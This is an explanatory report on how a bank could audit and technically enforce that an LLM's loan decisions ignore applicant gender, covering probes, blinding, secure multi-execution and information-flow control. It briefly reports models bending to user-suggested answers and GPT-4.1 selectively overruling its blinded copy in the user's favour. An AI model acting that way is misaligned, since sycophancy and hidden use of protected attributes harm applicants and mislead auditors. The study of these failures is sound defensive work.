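Reading a model's internal state provides weaker evidence than editing it. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) examined gender bias in five open models with and without written reasoning, but did not edit their internal states. The questions did not contain enough information for an answer, so the right response was always to abstain. Written reasoning had mixed effects. On one benchmark it raised Llama 3 8B's abstention rate from 43% to 76%, while on another it lowered the rate for QwQ, a reasoning model, from 85% to 68%.

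In three of the models, certain attention heads focused on the stereotypical option when the model was about to choose it. Written reasoning made this attention more balanced. Pearman and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or an abstention. Most probes predicted this well, even in layers with little biased attention, and the researchers conclude that reasoning changed the models only superficially.

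The probes predicted the model's own answer, but this doesn't show what caused the answer, because a model about to give an answer is likely to carry information about it in any case. Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that the causal role of attention is disputed and that data leakage may have inflated the probes' scores. In the bank's case, a probe that could read gender from the model's state would show that the model had the information, but not that the decision depended on it.

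### Results, inputs and access

The table sets out what the bank's auditor could conclude from each method and what access it requires.

| Method | If it finds an effect | If it finds none | Inputs covered | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment on the live system | Strong evidence that the attribute matters somewhere in the process | No proof of absence | Applications like those submitted | Ability to submit applications |
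| Counterfactual pairs on a fixed model | Proof, if the model is deterministic and the flip is repeatable | An upper limit on the flip rate | The population sampled | Repeated runs of one version |
| GIF | The output responds to small changes in a span | No local response, to a first approximation | One prompt and changes close to it | Weights, or a substitute model |
| Sightline | The span probably reached the output | A limited miss rate, averaged over programs | Prompts like those used for calibration | Attention weights, or a substitute model |
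| Edit of the internal state | The edited part affects the decision | No effect from that particular edit | Prompts like those used to find the part | Ability to change the model's calculations |

Substitute models need particular care in a discrimination audit because biases can differ between models. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could stand in for one 200 times larger in a search for hidden instructions, and Xu and colleagues had models analyse one another's outputs with little loss of accuracy. Hidden instructions may affect many models in similar ways, but in Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants, while Llama favoured Asian and Latino ones. If a bank used one of these models and an auditor studied it with the other, the auditor could miss a bias or report one that the bank's model does not have.

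## Can data flow be enforced instead of declared?

Data flow can be enforced for any entry that the bank can separate from the rest of the form. The bank's software decides what text each call to the model contains, and the model cannot use a gender entry that it never receives. An auditor can confirm this from the software without trusting the trace. The bank could give each step a separate call, remove gender before the first call, or give the model a copy of each form with gender set to the same value. But gender can still influence the decision through the rest of the form and through what the model learned in training.

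### A separate call for each step

In the original trace, the model wrote all four steps in one call with the whole form in view. The bank could run them like this instead:

1. Ordinary code divides 1,200 by 4,000.
2. A call to the model receives only the employment history and returns "stable".
3. A new call receives 0.30 and "stable" and returns "acceptable risk".
4. A last call receives "acceptable risk" and returns "approve".

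Each step is now modular because the model receives only the inputs declared for that step. Gender cannot affect the order of the steps because the bank fixed that order in advance. The four conditions for noninterference therefore hold, as long as the calls share no memory and the employment history stays the same when the gender entry changes.

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, used an early form of this design for logic problems. One model call selects relevant facts, and another draws a conclusion from them without seeing the question, which keeps the model from guessing the answer and ignoring the reasoning. On ten tasks, a small model performed nearly twice as well with this method as with chain-of-thought prompting. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, then had the selecting model write only the numbers of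 the sentences it chose. Ordinary code copied out those sentences, so the model could not invent or alter a fact.

For the bank, the call that selects facts would be the weak point because it receives all the data. Gender could still affect which facts that call passes on from the employment history, so the bank would have to withhold gender from it too.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) tests whether a structured format helps without isolation. The model either reasoned in prose, broke the question into subquestions within one call, or answered each subquestion in a separate call. The paper also measures how much accuracy changed when the prompt contained a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by the user.

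| Reasoning | Accuracy | Change with a biasing feature (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 86.0% | −11.3 |
| Subquestions in one call | 85.6% | −16.0 |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | −3.6 |

The structured format did not protect the model when everything ran in one call, but splitting the work into separate calls removed most of the effect. The rest probably remained because the final call still included the original question. The model was an early version of Claude, so the sizes of these effects may be different in newer models.

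Newer systems also control the choice of steps. When *SPA* checks an agent's plan, it also gives each step the labels of any condition that decides whether the step runs. If a plan contained "if the applicant is a woman, run `verify`", the output of `verify` would carry the label "gender". Unlike a reasoning trace, a plan has to state this condition.

### Removing the attribute before any call

A simpler option is to delete the gender entry and leave the model's reasoning unrestricted. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) demonstrated that the deletion has to happen before the model sees the form. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each was written in eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races. A ninth, blinded version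 mentioned neither gender nor race and referred to the person as "they".

They measured each answer as the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", which is the log odds of "yes". The table shows the average distance from the answer to the blinded version. A distance of 1.34 can raise the chance of "yes" from 50% to 79%.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
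| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full version, then a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

These distances include shifts that affect every group equally, so they overstate discrimination. The instructions reduced but did not eliminate the differences between groups, and after the redaction Christian and Mazor found no significant effect of race or gender. But with every method, the models still answered differently than when they had never seen the information.

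Next, the models could send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy cannot use details it does not receive, but the models often redacted badly. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of its requests and Qwen in 78%. It would be safer for the bank's own software to remove the entry.

The bank should also take the decision directly from the blinded copy, because a model that knows the applicant's gender could overrule the copy selectively. In a related experiment on disputes between two people, GPT-4.1 accepted its blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

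Removing gender is harder when the language marks it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), an audit of anonymised German CVs, notes that most earlier research used English, where grammatical gender matters less. In German, even a job title can reveal gender, since a female engineer is an "Ingenieurin" and a male one an "Ingenieur".

### Deciding from a copy with a fixed default

Sometimes the bank needs the applicant's gender for another purpose, such as addressing a letter. Secure multi-execution allows this without letting gender affect the decision. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) describes the technique, which runs a program once for each security level. Each copy may produce only the outputs at its own level, and it receives default values in place of inputs it may not see. One example in the paper is a web page with code that secretly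 sends the text of a user's email to an outsider. The copy that contacts the outsider gets "undefined" instead of the email, so the request reveals nothing about the email.

The bank would run two copies of its decision procedure. One reads the real form and may write "Dear Ms Smith", but its loan decision is discarded. The other reads the same form with gender set to a default, such as "not stated", and makes the decision. If P is the original procedure and g0 the default, the new procedure is

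Q(g, u) = P(g0, u).

For any two genders g1 and g2, therefore,

Q(g1, u) = P(g0, u) = Q(g2, u).

This is noninterference, and the proof does not require a trace or knowledge of how P works. The result holds even if the model reasons badly or leaves inputs out of its steps. It also holds if the model samples its answers, as long as the random draws do not depend on the real gender. Devriese and Piessens prove a more general result for deterministic programs with many inputs and outputs. Their result also rules out leaks through timing and termination.

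Devriese and Piessens also prove that the method leaves a program's results unchanged if the program already satisfied noninterference and finishes normally. In the bank's case, P(g0, u) would then equal P(g, u) for every applicant. If the two copies of a deterministic procedure produce different loan decisions, the original procedure must have used gender. They suggest warning the user about such differences.

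The default does not affect whether noninterference holds, but it can affect who gets a loan. Suppose the model accepts debt ratios of up to 0.35 for men and 0.28 for women. It would approve an applicant with a ratio of 0.30 if the default is "man" but deny the same applicant if the default is "woman". A default can also contradict the rest of the form. If every applicant is listed as a man, a history that mentions maternity leave may look like an error, which would mostly harm women. A blank entry avoids the contradiction, though the history still reveals gender.

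In tests on JavaScript programs, running the copies one after the other usually at least doubled the running time. Running them in parallel added only 2% to 25% to the running time but used 50% to 100% more memory. If only the decision needs the model, the bank can avoid the second run because ordinary code can address the letter. Secure multi-execution with a blank default then amounts to deleting the entry.

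Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, adapted the method to allow declassification, which a lender that may lawfully use age would need.

### A proof for programs that call a model

The LLMbda calculus, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language that enforces limits on data flow in every program written in it, including code that a model writes during the run. Every value and every conversation with the model has a label. A conversation's label combines the labels of everything the program has sent, and each reply inherits it. The labels do not depend on the model's own account of its inputs.

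To get a summary without the label "gender", the program has to ask for it in a conversation that never contained gender. In simplified notation:

```
fork (
    clear
    ask("Describe this employment history in one word: " + history)
)
```

Here `fork` creates a temporary copy of the conversation and `clear` empties it. If the program had sent the whole form and then asked for a summary in the same conversation, the reply would carry the label "gender". The programmer can add a check that stops the program before a value with that label reaches the decision.

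The central theorem compares two runs of a program that differ only in labelled data. If the program always finishes, every unlabelled result has the same probability in both runs. The proof uses a second version of the program that skips any computation once it depends on the labelled data. This version treats men and women identically, and it produces each unlabelled result at least as often as the real program does for either group. The second version's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and the real program's add up to 1 for each group if it always finishes. The two versions must therefore give each result the same probability, which makes the real program's probabilities the same for men and women.

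The guarantee is weaker if some runs do not finish, because the approval rates can then differ by as much as the share of unfinished runs, as in the earlier example where ten of 100 women got no decision. A run that a label check stops also counts as unfinished.

The theorem assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation the model receives and on chance. A provider that let the model remember other conversations would break this assumption. The model doesn't have to be honest, accurate or unbiased, but the programmer has to label the data correctly, and Garby and colleagues treat all data sources as part of the program. If an outside credit agency knew the applicant's gender and used it in a score, the theorem would not protect the applicant unless the score carried the same label as gender.

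### Accuracy and over-tainting

Isolation can lower accuracy, as it did in the subquestion experiment and when Cohen and Cohen ran single steps separately. A loan officer who reads only "stable" can't ask how long the applicant has worked in the same trade. The bank could pass on a fuller summary, but that would give more clues to the applicant's gender.

Strict labels can also stop legitimate work. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL, which protects AI agents from hidden instructions, on 16 banking tasks with three attempts each. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Their own agent completed 36 with enforcement always on, partly because it could make explicit exceptions. In tests with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing this ability reduced completed attempts from 36 to 30. The margins of error are wide, and the labels marked untrusted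 data rather than protected attributes. Blocking gender should stop less of a bank's legitimate work, because assessing a loan does not require it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a less restrictive approach by Siddiqui and colleagues. They identify which messages influenced a response, then regenerate it from only those messages. The new response is about as useful and can carry fewer labels. In the bank's case, the choice of messages would need checking, since the forbidden entry could influence it.

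### Mixed text and proxies

All these designs work best when the forbidden information has its own field. But gender might also appear within an employment history, as in "She returned from maternity leave in March and was promoted in June." If the bank labels the whole history "gender", strict enforcement blocks any decision that uses it. Without the label, the pronoun and the mention of maternity leave can still influence the decision.

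The bank could have a model rewrite the history without gendered details, but that model would read the details first, and they could still affect its wording. Using a fixed rule to replace pronouns carries less risk but leaves phrases like "maternity leave" in place.

Tracking influence through rewritten text is possible but imperfect. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that infers whether content from a labelled source influenced an agent's later actions. In 400 test scenarios, it missed 13 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. It missed some of the flows because repeated paraphrasing had left only indirect signs of the source. A bank could rely on such a tool for an estimate but not a guarantee.

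Even a perfect separation of fields would not remove proxies. In Q(g, u) = P(g0, u), the decision still depends on all of u, including the hobbies from which Tan and colleagues' models inferred gender and the colleges that seemed to signal race in Karvonen and Marks' experiment. Isolation can limit how many clues the model sees together, but a call that receives the whole history can still combine the clues in that history.

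### Associations learned in training

A model trained on decisions by loan officers who were harder on women may have learned to penalize career breaks. Removing gender from a new application does not remove this penalty, because it is already in the model's weights. Some researchers have therefore extended noninterference to training data.

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, define non-interference for users who may each see only certain documents. Changing any document that a user may not see must not change the probabilities of the model's outputs for that user. They compared two systems that satisfy this definition. One trains a separate model for each user. The other leaves private documents out of training and lets the model look up the permitted ones when needed. The lookup system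 performed better and adapted more easily when permissions changed.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, keep the private data in training but divide it into domains. Each domain trains only one small module, called an expert. When a user asks a question, the system combines the most relevant experts among those the user may access. An ordinary model of this type uses all its training data to learn how to choose experts, so its choices could reveal forbidden data. Tiwari and colleagues designed selection rules that use only permitted domains.

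In tests on two older language models, GPT-2 and OPT, the permitted experts improved a standard measure of text prediction by 38% for ordinary text and by 44% to 62% for code, compared with training on public data alone. Responses took at most 1.9% longer when the experts ran in parallel.

A bank could train a separate expert on the decisions of a branch with a history of discriminating against women, then switch that expert off. Those decisions would then have no influence on new applicants. But the method excludes whole collections of data, so it can't remove an idea that also appears in other collections. If other branches also discriminated against women, the experts trained on their decisions could acquire the same bias. The shared base model could too, since ordinary text is full of stereotypes and nobody can put them all in one domain.

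### What declarations are still for

Once the bank enforces the flow, an incomplete declaration can no longer hide the use of the gender entry. The declared inputs of each step become a list of what the software may send, and the auditor can compare that list with the text of each call. Christian and Mazor similarly argue that the requests sent to their blinded copies are a better record than a reasoning trace, because they are the actual text the copies received.

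However, enforcement limits which inputs a step can use without showing which ones it did use. A step that receives an applicant's income, debts and college may base its answer on the college alone. A declaration can suggest which of the permitted inputs mattered. A rejected applicant will want to know this, and a regulator concerned about proxies may ask about it.

The bank can partly test such a declaration. Wutschitz and colleagues call a set of data a source of an output if the system would give the same output from that set alone. Suppose the model denies a loan and declares that it used only the debt ratio and employment history. The bank can run the model again without the applicant's college, repeating the run several times if the model samples its answers. If the probability of denial changes, the declaration left out data that affected the decision.

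If the probability stays the same, the declared inputs are enough to explain the denial, but other sets of inputs may be too. The model might turn down an applicant with high debts and a patchy history for either reason alone. Each would then be a source, and the test could not show the applicant which one the model had used.
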